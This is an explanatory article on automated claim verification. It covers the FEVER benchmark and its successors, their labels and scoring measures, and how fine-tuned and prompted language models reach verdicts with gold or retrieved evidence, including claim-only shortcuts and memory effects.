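# Automated claim verification with gold and retrieved evidence

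## The task, its three labels and the FEVER benchmark

Automated claim verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim, which is usually a one-sentence statement. A verification system takes the claim, reads some text that bears on it and returns one of three verdicts: *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information* (NEI). Much of the interest comes from journalism, where fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of dubious statements. Most research uses benchmarks, which are collections of claims for which people have already decided the verdict and marked the sentences that justify it. The best known is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia.

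The same model is much more accurate on these benchmarks when given evidence sentences picked by human annotators than when given sentences retrieved by a search program. This gap matters to anyone who hopes to use such systems against real misinformation, where nobody has picked out the evidence beforehand.

The same claim can receive different verdicts depending on the evidence. One example in the FEVER paper is the claim "Shakira is Canadian". If the only evidence is a Wikipedia sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer and record producer, the verdict under FEVER's rules is NEI, since a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence leaves that open. If the evidence were instead the made-up sentence "She was denied Canadian citizenship", the verdict would be refuted. If it were "She became a Canadian citizen as a child", also made up, the verdict would be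 supported.

A verdict therefore depends on both the claim and the text it is checked against. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" for this reason, as they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tests this dependence by holding a FEVER claim fixed, swapping the evidence and checking whether the model's verdict changes accordingly.

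NEI is the easiest label to misread. *ContextClaim* (2026) points out that in FEVER it marks a factual claim for which the evidence is insufficient, whereas some other datasets have a separate category for sentences that cannot be checked at all. FEVER leaves out most such sentences by excluding the 6.63% of claims that its annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered."

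### From claim to verdict

Most systems work in three steps, which *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) lists as document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification. The FEVER claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the ..." illustrates what each step has to do.

1. Document search compares the claim with the pages of Wikipedia and returns a handful of them. Here it needs to return two, the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots and the page on Los Angeles County.
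2. Sentence selection ranks the sentences on those pages and keeps the few that look most relevant. One sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another gives that county as the most populous in the country.
3. A verdict model reads the claim together with the selected sentences and chooses a label. With both sentences it can answer "supported". With only one it has no good ground for that answer.

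The third step on its own is an older problem called natural language inference (or textual entailment), in which the dataset supplies the passage and the model only has to judge it. Claim verification adds the search, which can be harder than in question answering because a question usually contains the information needed to find its answer, while a false claim may not contain what is needed to find the evidence against it. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island." refutes it without mentioning Fiji.

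*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) credits FEVER with making this pipeline standard, and current work still follows it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, call the operations retrieval, selection and judgement. They add a fourth, search control, for systems that decide what to look up next and when to stop.

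The verdict model reads gold or retrieved evidence. *Gold evidence*, also called oracle evidence, is the set of passages that human annotators marked as settling the claim or bearing on it, which researchers give directly to the model. *Retrieved evidence* is the set of passages that a search system found without knowing which ones the annotators chose. The system searches a collection called the evidence store, which in FEVER contains about 25 million Wikipedia sentences.

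FEVER has no gold evidence for NEI claims, since the annotators recorded sentences only when they reached one of the other two verdicts. Anyone who wants to train or test a model "with gold evidence" on all three labels has to choose substitute sentences for the NEI claims. Thorne and colleagues tried two methods, drawing a sentence at random from the whole of Wikipedia and taking one from the page that their search program ranked closest to the claim. A random sentence usually has nothing to do with the claim, so a model can spot it easily. A sentence from a related page is much more like the relevant-looking but inadequate evidence that real searches return. Gold-evidence scores on FEVER therefore depend partly on how the substitutes were chosen.

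### Building FEVER

The dataset contains 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote and checked in separate stages. For the writing stage, Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. An annotator saw one sentence and wrote claims from it, each stating a single fact about the subject of the page. To keep the claims from just paraphrasing the sentence, the annotator also saw the opening sentences of the pages it linked to. For example, an annotator combined a sentence listing India's neighbours with the opening of the page on China to write the claim that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

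The annotators then altered their own claims in six ways. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK."

| Alteration | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negation | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitution of something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitution of something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
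| Specialisation | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Generalisation | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

Some alterations keep the verdict, some reverse it, and others produce a claim for which Wikipedia has no evidence. Negation gave the most trouble. In trials, most annotators just added "not", so the organisers redesigned the interface to discourage this. The finished claims are artificial, because annotators wrote them for the dataset, and they average 9.4 tokens (roughly, words).

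In the second stage, annotators labelled the claims. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. The interface showed them the introduction of that page and of the pages it linked to, and they could add any other Wikipedia page by pasting its address. For a supported or refuted verdict, they had to mark the sentences that justified it. Under the guidelines, they were to judge whether those sentences alone, without their own knowledge of the world, gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

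The labels depend heavily on the small rules developed for this question. A Wikipedia page that describes someone as an actor does not refute the claim that the person was a lawyer, because people can have more than one job. A person has only one place of birth, so a sentence naming a different town refutes a claim about where someone was born. Evidence that someone won five Academy Awards supports the claim that they won three, since anyone who won five also won three. To refute a claim that a person was in a film, an annotator needed to find that the person was born after its release or first acted years later. These rules set a strict standard for refutation, so many claims that an ordinary reader would call false are labelled NEI.

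Half of the claims are supported (93,367), 23% are refuted (43,107) and 26% are NEI (48,971). Only the training data is imbalanced, with 80,035 supported claims and 29,775 refuted ones. The development and test sets have equal numbers of each label, so a model biased toward "supported" gains no advantage from that bias at test time. All claims drawn from the same Wikipedia page are in the same set.

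Most claims need little evidence, but for 16.82% of claims annotators had to combine several sentences, and for 12.15% those sentences came from more than one page. Many claims also have more than one set of evidence sentences, each sufficient on its own.

To measure how consistently people apply the labels, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims and computed Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts luck:

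$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the average share of annotator pairs who agree on a claim, and $P_e$ is the share who would agree if everyone drew labels at random in their overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. FEVER's kappa is 0.6841. If the sampled claims had the same label proportions as the whole dataset, $P_e$ is about 0.38, and pairs of annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the claims on average. That is respectable given that each annotator also had to find the evidence, and a comparable inference dataset that supplied the passage had a kappa of 0.7. The labels seem sound, since the organisers checked 227 examples by hand and found only 4 with the wrong label. The marked evidence is less complete. Ordinary annotators found 72.36% of the sentences found by expert annotators who had no suggested time limit.

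### Label accuracy, FEVER score and the other measures

*Label accuracy* is the share of claims that receive the right verdict, whatever evidence the system returned. The *FEVER score* is stricter. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, used it to rank the 23 teams that entered the first public contest on the dataset. Write $y$ for the correct label of a claim, $\hat{y}$ for the system's label, $E_1, \dots, E_k$ for the alternative sets of gold sentences and $\hat{E}$ for the sentences the system returned. The claim earns a point when

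$$\hat{y} = y \quad\text{and}\quad \big(y = \text{NEI} \ \text{ or } \ E_j \subseteq \hat{E} \text{ for some } j\big),$$

and the FEVER score is the share of claims that earn one. Half of a two-sentence set earns nothing. An NEI claim needs no evidence.

*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) includes the claim "Lily James has been on TV," which has two alternative gold sets. One is a single sentence reporting that James's acting career began in a British television series. The other pairs a sentence about James's role in *Downton Abbey* with one identifying *Downton Abbey* as a television series. The table below shows this claim and three from earlier, with answers from an imaginary system.

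| Claim | Correct label | System's label | Evidence returned | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily James has been on TV | supported | supported | only the first sentence of the *Downton Abbey* pair | 1 | 0 |
| The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA | supported | supported | both gold sentences and three irrelevant ones | 1 | 1 |
| Shakira is Canadian | NEI | NEI | none | 1 | 1 |
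| Fiji's largest island is Kauai | refuted | NEI | the gold sentence about Kauai | 0 | 0 |

Label accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and the FEVER score is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The Lily James claim received the right verdict but doesn't count toward the FEVER score because the search missed some of the evidence. The verdict model mislabelled the Fiji claim even though the search had found the necessary evidence.

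The three irrelevant sentences in the second row do not lower the score. The official scoring program, sheffieldnlp's *FEVER Scorer*, reads the first five sentences a system returns and ignores the rest without penalty, so systems benefit from returning five. In the 2018 contest, 92% of the evidence Papelo returned matched the annotators' choice, but Papelo found a complete set for only half of the claims that needed one. Only 24% of Athene's evidence matched, but Athene found a complete set for 85% of those claims and finished ahead of Papelo. The winner, UNC-NLP, reached a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%. The four-point difference comes from claims that it labelled correctly without returning a complete set of annotated evidence.

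A program that always answers NEI scores 33.33% on both measures, because the test set is balanced across the three labels and NEI needs no evidence. The baseline system in the original FEVER paper had a lower FEVER score, 31.87%.

*Recall at k* evaluates the search alone by measuring how often the needed evidence is among the first *k* results. The FEVER scorer calculates the share of claims needing evidence for which the system returned a complete set. In the table above, that is two out of three, or 67%. Some researchers instead calculate the share of individual pages or sentences found, which gives higher figures when a claim needs several pieces of evidence.

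*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with equal weight given to every label, however rare. For each label, precision is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, recall is the share of claims deserving the label that received it, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The imaginary system has an F1 of 1 for supported, 0.67 for NEI (it used the label twice and was right once) and 0 for refuted, which it never used. Its macro F1 is therefore 56%, compared with an accuracy of 75%. The two measures also differ for current models. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was given gold evidence for 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims with four labels, and had an accuracy of 87.3% and a macro F1 of 71.2%.

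### FEVER 2.0, HoVer and FEVEROUS

Three later datasets change one or more parts of this design. For FEVER 2.0, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, invited some teams to build systems, others to write new claims that would make those systems fail, and a last group to fix the weaknesses this exposed. Every system scored lower on the adversarial claims. DOMLIN, which did best on the original test set among the systems from the building round, dropped from a FEVER score of 68.46% on that set to a weighted average of 35.82% on the adversarial claims.

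*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) lengthens the search with 26,171 claims that need evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. The claims often replace a name with a description that the system must first resolve. *HoVer* merges refuted and NEI into a single label, "not supported", because people could not consistently tell them apart. When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, 63% of the labels matched under the three-way scheme and 90% under the two-way one.

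The 87,026 claims in *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) draw on evidence from whole Wikipedia articles, including tables. Annotators had to mark relevant evidence for NEI claims too, so a system must retrieve evidence to score on any label. FEVEROUS also changed the boundary between refuted and NEI claims, a distinction HoVer had dropped. Its annotators asked themselves whether the claim would have misled them, given the evidence. By that test, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer refutes "Shakira is Canadian". The same claim and sentence therefore have different correct labels in FEVER and FEVEROUS, even though the teams behind them overlap, and a model that learns the labelling rule of one will lose points on the other.

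Kappa for FEVEROUS was 0.65, slightly below FEVER's. The annotators disagreed mostly because they had found different evidence. When Aly and colleagues looked only at claims for which the annotators had picked identical evidence, agreement on the verdict rose to 0.92.

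## How a model reaches a verdict when the evidence is given

Once the claim $c$ and the evidence $E$ are fixed, choosing a verdict is a classification problem. The verdict model takes both texts and computes $p(y \mid c, E)$, the probability of each label $y$. In the years after FEVER, most teams built verdict models by *fine-tuning*, which means training a general-purpose language model further on labelled claims. Many researchers now give a large language model written instructions instead, without any further training.

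### A fine-tuned verdict model

*BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification* (Soleimani, Monz and Worring, 2019) describes a simple example of such a model. It is built on BERT, a neural network already trained to fill in hidden words in a very large body of text, and it gets from text to verdict in four steps.

1. The program joins the claim and one evidence sentence into a single sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the two texts. It also puts the title of the Wikipedia page before the evidence sentence, because a sentence that begins "He is best known for his vlogs" is useless without the person's name.
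2. BERT represents each word or word fragment as a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer recomputes every vector using all the others, so the words of the claim come to reflect the words of the evidence. The final vector at the opening marker, $h$, serves as a summary of the pair.
3. A small output layer turns the summary into three scores, one per label: $z = Wh + b$. Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$.
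4. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

FEVER includes the claim "Furia is adapted from a short story by Anna Politkovskaya." The gold sentence describes *Furia* as a French film adapted from a story by Julio Cortázar, so the correct label is refuted. The table shows scores a model might give, invented for illustration.

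| Label | Score $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| supported | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.16 |
| refuted | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.74 |
| NEI | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.10 |

The verdict is the label with the highest probability, which here is refuted. During training the program also computes the *cross-entropy loss*, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss in this example is about 0.31. If the correct label had been supported, the loss would have been about 1.81, because the loss is larger when the model is confident in a wrong label. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the probability minus 1 for the correct label and the probability itself for the others, which gives −0.26 for refuted, +0.16 for supported and +0.10 for NEI. A training step therefore changes the network to raise the refuted score and lower the other two, with supported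 lowered more than NEI.

Soleimani and colleagues trained their model this way on 722,000 claim-evidence pairs, going through the full set twice. This training is essential. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2019) tested their system without fine-tuning BERT on FEVER, and its accuracy was close to random guessing.

### Combining several sentences

A search usually returns about five sentences, but BERT as described above judges them one at a time. Soleimani and colleagues combined the verdicts by labelling the claim supported if any sentence supports it, refuted if at least one sentence refutes it and none supports it, and NEI otherwise.

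This rule fails when the evidence is spread over several sentences. Zhou and colleagues give the example claim "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist." One sentence on Jardine's page describes him as an American musician who co-founded the Beach Boys, and another describes him as the band's rhythm guitarist. Neither sentence is enough alone, so a model that judged each one correctly would return NEI for both, and the rule would give NEI.

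The simplest way to combine several evidence sentences is to concatenate them so that BERT reads them as one text. Zhou and colleagues compared this with a model that judged each sentence separately and kept the verdict for the most relevant one. Concatenation was right on 73.67% of FEVER's development claims, and judging sentences separately was right on 73.30%. The difference may be so small because most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence.

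*GEAR* itself uses graph attention. Each evidence sentence, encoded together with the claim, becomes a node in a network, and every node is connected to every other. A small neural network scores how useful node $j$ is to node $i$, and softmax turns these scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Each node then takes on a weighted average of all the nodes' vectors:

$$h_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

After this exchange, the vector for the sentence about Jardine's nationality also carries information about his instrument. A final layer then combines the nodes and predicts a label. *GEAR* reached 74.84% accuracy on the development set. On 7,870 harder claims (the NEI claims and those that no single sentence can settle), two rounds of exchange raised accuracy from 66.17% to 67.44%.

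Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network*, refined this design into a model known as KGAT. Every node $n^p$ in the evidence graph $G$ makes its own prediction after the exchange, and the model weights each prediction by how relevant that sentence seems to be:

$$P(y \mid G) = \sum_{p} P(y \mid n^p, G)\, P(n^p \mid G)$$

Suppose the nationality sentence has a weight of 0.5 and gives "supported" a probability of 0.8, the guitarist sentence has a weight of 0.4 and gives a probability of 0.9, and a stray sentence about a rock climber called Ray Jardine has a weight of 0.1 and gives a probability of 0.1. The weighted total for "supported" is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.77$.

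KGAT uses the "kernels" in its name to determine the weights. It compares every word in one text with every word in another, which gives a table of similarities. The kernels are 21 bell-shaped functions, each centred on a different level of similarity, that measure how many word pairs lie near each level. This lets the model tell a few exact matches from many loose ones. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary graph attention spread its weight almost evenly over the five sentences, whereas KGAT concentrated it on a few. KGAT's top-ranked sentence alone covered nearly 80% of the gold evidence.

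KGAT's verdicts were modestly more accurate than those of ordinary graph attention. With gold evidence supplied, KGAT scored 85.15% on claims that need several sentences of evidence, and ordinary graph attention scored 84.39%. KGAT scored 82.62% on claims that need one sentence, so claims that need several were no harder for it once it had all the evidence.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *LOREN*, split up the claim instead of the evidence. Their model estimates a verdict for each phrase $i$ in the claim and combines the estimates by logical rules. A claim is supported only if every phrase is, and refuted if at least one phrase is:

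$$P(\text{supported}) = \prod_i P_i(\text{supported}), \qquad P(\text{refuted}) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - P_i(\text{refuted})\big)$$

The remaining probability goes to NEI. An advantage of *LOREN* is that it can point to the phrase that makes a claim false. One of its mistakes resembles the Shakira example. The claim was that the footballer Ashley Cole is Iranian, and the evidence gave only his birth in England, which does not rule out a second nationality. *LOREN* chose refuted (0.522) over the correct label, NEI (0.464).

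Larger models eventually improved accuracy more than these specialised designs did. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the best version of KGAT had a label accuracy of 75.96% on the FEVER test set and *LOREN* had 76.42%. LisT5, built on a language model almost ten times larger, reached 79.35%. These systems did not all use the same search method, so the verdict models account for only part of the differences.

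### Prompted language models

A large language model can do the same job from written instructions. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a typical prompt for scientific claims with three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B). The prompt contains the claim and five evidence sentences. It tells the model to use nothing else, to answer with one of three labels in a fixed format, and to check numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately".

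The prompt has to explain the difference between refuted and NEI, which FEVER's annotators learned from their guidelines. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, includes a "critical rule" that if the evidence does not mention something, the verdict is "insufficient" and never "refuted". It illustrates the rule with three worked examples. Without the rule, a model tends to treat missing evidence as contrary evidence and marks too many claims false.

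A prompted model also reaches its verdict through softmax, but over its whole vocabulary instead of three labels. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, read the verdict from the probabilities of the next word. They add up the probabilities of all the words that mean "true" and do the same for "false":

$$p_T = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{T}} P(w \mid c), \qquad p_F = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{F}} P(w \mid c)$$

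The difference $|p_T - p_F|$ indicates how certain the model is, except that Wang and colleagues set certainty to 1 when the two most likely words point to the same verdict. These formulas contain no $E$ because the model is deliberately asked about the claim alone. The system searches for evidence only if the answer looks uncertain or the model's explanations contradict one another. This can save searches, but some verdicts then come entirely from the model's memory, which can also happen in systems that do supply evidence.

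### Verdicts from the claim alone

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the correct label. If something in the claim predicts that label, the model can lower its loss without using the evidence.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER claims with the evidence removed. It classified 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The winning system of the 2018 contest, which used evidence, scored 69.7%. The difference is larger with better evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, scored 61.50% from the claim alone and 88.93% with an evidence sentence. With the NEI claims left out, the scores were 79.09% and 92.24%.

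Much of the explanation lies in how annotators wrote false claims. Schuster and colleagues looked for telltale phrases with a measure called local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The score is high when a phrase $w$ is common and also much more likely than average to occur with label $l$. The highest-ranking phrases for refuted claims were mostly negations. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 90% for "yet to" and 88% for "failed to". The development set had the same pattern. FEVER's organisers had tried to discourage annotators from simply adding "not", evidently with limited success.

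A claim-only model might also do better than guessing because it learned some of the facts in training. To separate this from the effect of wording, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler model twice, once with word vectors learned from a large body of text and once with random vectors, which carry no knowledge. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing came from wording. BERT's higher score could come from either wording or knowledge, since BERT had been trained on Wikipedia.

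They then built a *symmetric test set* in which the claim alone gives no clue to the label. For each original claim and evidence sentence, they wrote a new claim and a new evidence sentence that state a contrary fact. Matching each claim with each evidence sentence gives four pairs, as in this example about the basketball player Magic Johnson.

| Claim | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
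|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | refuted | supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | supported | refuted |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a model that sees only the claim will score 50%. Two people checked 285 of the set's 956 pairs and agreed with the labels in 94% of cases. BERT scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's development set but 58.3% on the newly written pairs. The 2018 winner's score fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Some of the new sentences are odd or false, which could have contributed to the drop, but scores this close to 50% suggest that the models relied heavily on the claim.

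Several teams tried to correct this in training. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to claims that contained a telltale phrase but had an unexpected label, such as supported claims with "did not". BERT gained 3.3 points on the new pairs and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained the main model alongside a claim-only one and gained up to 9.8 points on the symmetric test. The program multiplies the two models' probabilities before it computes the loss, so the main model learns little from claims that the claim-only model already gets right. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) used a small, weak model to find the easy examples, so the bias did not have to be specified in advance. This raised BERT from 55.1% to 60.0% on the symmetric test but lowered its score on the ordinary development set by 3.6 points.

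### VitaminC's contrastive pairs

Another approach is to change the training data so that the shortcut stops working. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) does this with Wikipedia revisions. When an editor changes a fact, the old and new versions of the sentence are almost identical, but one can support a claim that the other refutes. For example, an editor updated worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that they were above 5 million.

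The annotators looked at 304,671 revised sentences and found a factual change in 107,056. The sentences with factual changes gave 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 pairs came from FEVER, where annotators rewrote the evidence to reverse the verdict.

The loss function makes clear why such pairs help. Suppose that a claim appears twice in training, supported by one sentence and refuted by the other. A model that ignores the evidence has to give the same probability $p$ of "supported" both times. Even if it gives NEI no probability at all, its total loss on the two examples is

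$$-\log p - \log(1 - p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals about 1.39. Neither telltale phrases nor knowledge of the subject can bring it lower. The model has to pick up the difference between the two sentences.

Schuster and colleagues measured how often a model changed its verdict when they replaced a FEVER claim's evidence with a contrasting sentence. A small model trained on FEVER alone did so in 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%, and raised the rate for a larger version of the model from 65% to 91%. The larger model learned to follow the evidence while losing only 0.4 points of accuracy on FEVER itself, and it gained 8 points on adversarial claims from FEVER 2.0.

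Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, found that current models still benefit from training on altered claims. They supplied gold evidence for real claims about numbers and altered the claims. In one case, the evidence put US unemployment at 3.5%, and the altered claim put it at "six percent". A Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on ordinary claims correctly judged 95.8% of the true claims, but only 8.7% once they had been altered to be false. Adding altered claims to its training data raised the latter figure to 97.7%.

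GPT-5.4 Pro, a much stronger model without this training, scored 74.0% on the altered claims. That score probably understates how well it reads evidence. It was right on 86% to 93% of claims whose number had been reworded, made approximate, turned into a range or replaced at random. It did worst, at 17%, on claims whose number was covered by symbols. The researchers counted these claims as false, but a claim with no readable number would more naturally be NEI, which their true-or-false test did not offer.

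### Answers from a language model's memory

A prompted model that was never trained on FEVER relies less on telltale phrases and more on memory, because its training data probably included Wikipedia and much of the web.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) measures how well models verify claims when given no evidence. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 on nine datasets, on a 100-point scale that summarises the trade-off between precision and recall. The much smaller Phi-4-mini averaged 69.1 without evidence and 76.5 with retrieved documents, so GPT-4.1 did better from memory than Phi-4-mini did with retrieval. GPT-4.1 did less well from memory on the multilingual dataset X-Fact, where it scored 62.8.

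A model that has memorized many facts may still use the evidence it is given. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by removing the evidence. The model gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it. The program then deletes those sentences and prompts the model again, repeating this for several rounds. A model that depended on the evidence would switch to "not enough information" (NEI) as soon as the relevant sentences were gone.

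After evidence was deleted, the tested models often kept their original verdict, citing either an irrelevant sentence or nothing. Memorization may explain only part of this. One FEVER claim, for example, describes Queen as a British rock band formed in London, which a model is likely to have memorized. But FEVER's annotators also missed some valid evidence, so the remaining text can still justify a verdict. That becomes less likely with each round of deletions, yet accuracy levelled off above zero instead of continuing to fall.

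Deng and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles VitaminC. They train the model on each claim twice, with the full text $S$ and with a version $S_{\text{abl}}$ from which they have removed the gold evidence $E^*$:

$$L = -\log P(y, E^* \mid c, S) \;-\; \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S_{\text{abl}})$$

The second term penalises any verdict other than NEI once the evidence has been removed. Before it is removed, three other language models search for evidence that the annotators missed, so that a model is not penalised for finding it. On four datasets, models trained this way depended more on the evidence than conventionally fine-tuned models did.

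The form of the evidence also affects whether a model relies on it over its memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives models a false statement about a country's capital and then asks for the capital. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to repeat the false answer, with a median increase of 0.19 in its probability. A well-written passage can therefore override a model's memory, even when the memory is correct and the passage is wrong.

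### Gold evidence in a long prompt

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, measured memory and evidence use in the same models. They tested five open models from the Llama and Qwen families on 4,000 claims from HoVer, 4,000 from FEVEROUS and 907 from ClimateFEVER, a set of real claims about climate change. The models had to choose between supported and refuted, with no NEI option. The table shows their accuracy with the claim alone and with its gold evidence added.

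| Model | HoVer | FEVEROUS | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.84 |

Evidence helped every model on every dataset, by 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS but by only 1 to 8 on ClimateFEVER. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that the models can settle many claims from memory. The ClimateFEVER scores somewhat overstate this ability because, judging by the reported recall, about 72% of the claims have the same label. A program that always gave that label would match the score Llama-3.1-8B gets without evidence, though the larger models did better.

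HoVer is unusual because even gold evidence barely helped. Its claims require combining facts from up to four articles, which small models may fail to do. Its "not supported" label also includes claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, and a model that can only answer "supported" or "refuted" has no good option for those.

The researchers then hid the gold evidence in an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They made prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and put the evidence at eleven evenly spaced depths, from the beginning to the end, which gave 44 combinations for each model. The next table shows FEVEROUS results for three of the models. Each range runs from the worst prompt length to the best.

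| Model | Claim only | Gold evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start | Evidence halfway | Evidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.79–0.82 |

Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or end of the prompt and lowest when it came in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern in question answering and named it "lost in the middle". Accuracy also generally fell as prompts got longer, but both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Qwen3-32B was the least sensitive to length and position, and its average accuracy stayed above its claim-only score in every arrangement.

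Other models sometimes did worse with evidence buried in a long prompt than with no evidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.52 on FEVEROUS with the evidence halfway through a 16,000-token prompt, 10 points below its claim-only score. On ClimateFEVER, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.83 with no evidence but 0.54 with the evidence a fifth of the way into a prompt of the same length. The long irrelevant text seems to have kept these models from using either their memory or the evidence.

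This matters little for FEVER systems that pass on five short sentences, but it could matter a lot for systems that pass on whole web pages. The distracting text here is about llamas, whereas real searches return text on the same subject as the claim, which may be harder to ignore. Stronger models than these five may also cope better.

### Why the gap looks smaller than it is

Comparing gold with retrieved evidence is meant to show how much performance a system loses when its search is imperfect. The measured loss is smaller when the test includes claims the model can judge without evidence, because the model gives the same answer to those claims whatever the search finds.

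Let $s$ be the share of such claims and $q$ the model's accuracy on them. On the remaining claims, let its accuracy be $g$ with gold evidence and $r$ with retrieved evidence. Then

$$A_{\text{gold}} = sq + (1-s)g, \qquad A_{\text{retrieved}} = sq + (1-s)r,$$

$$A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{retrieved}} = (1-s)(g - r).$$

Suppose a model judges 60 of 100 claims from memory or the claims' wording and gets them all right. Of the other 40, it gets 36 right with gold evidence and 24 with retrieved evidence. Switching from gold to retrieved evidence then lowers overall accuracy by 12 points, from 96% to 84%, but lowers accuracy on those 40 claims by 30 points, from 90% to 60%.

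The claim-only score gives a rough idea of how much the dilution could matter. Qwen3-32B scored 0.85 on ClimateFEVER with gold evidence and 0.82 with none. If a search found nothing and the model fell back on its memory, its score would drop by only about three points, so readers could learn almost nothing about search quality from a small gap between the gold and retrieved scores on that dataset. On FEVEROUS, the same model scored 18 points lower without evidence. The FEVER score only partly solves the problem, because it requires a system to return the right evidence but doesn't measure whether the verdict model used it.

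Irrelevant or misleading evidence can also draw a model away from an answer it would have remembered, as the llama text apparently did. When this happens, the measured gap includes the resulting errors too, because the formula assumes that search results don't change the answers a model would give from memory.

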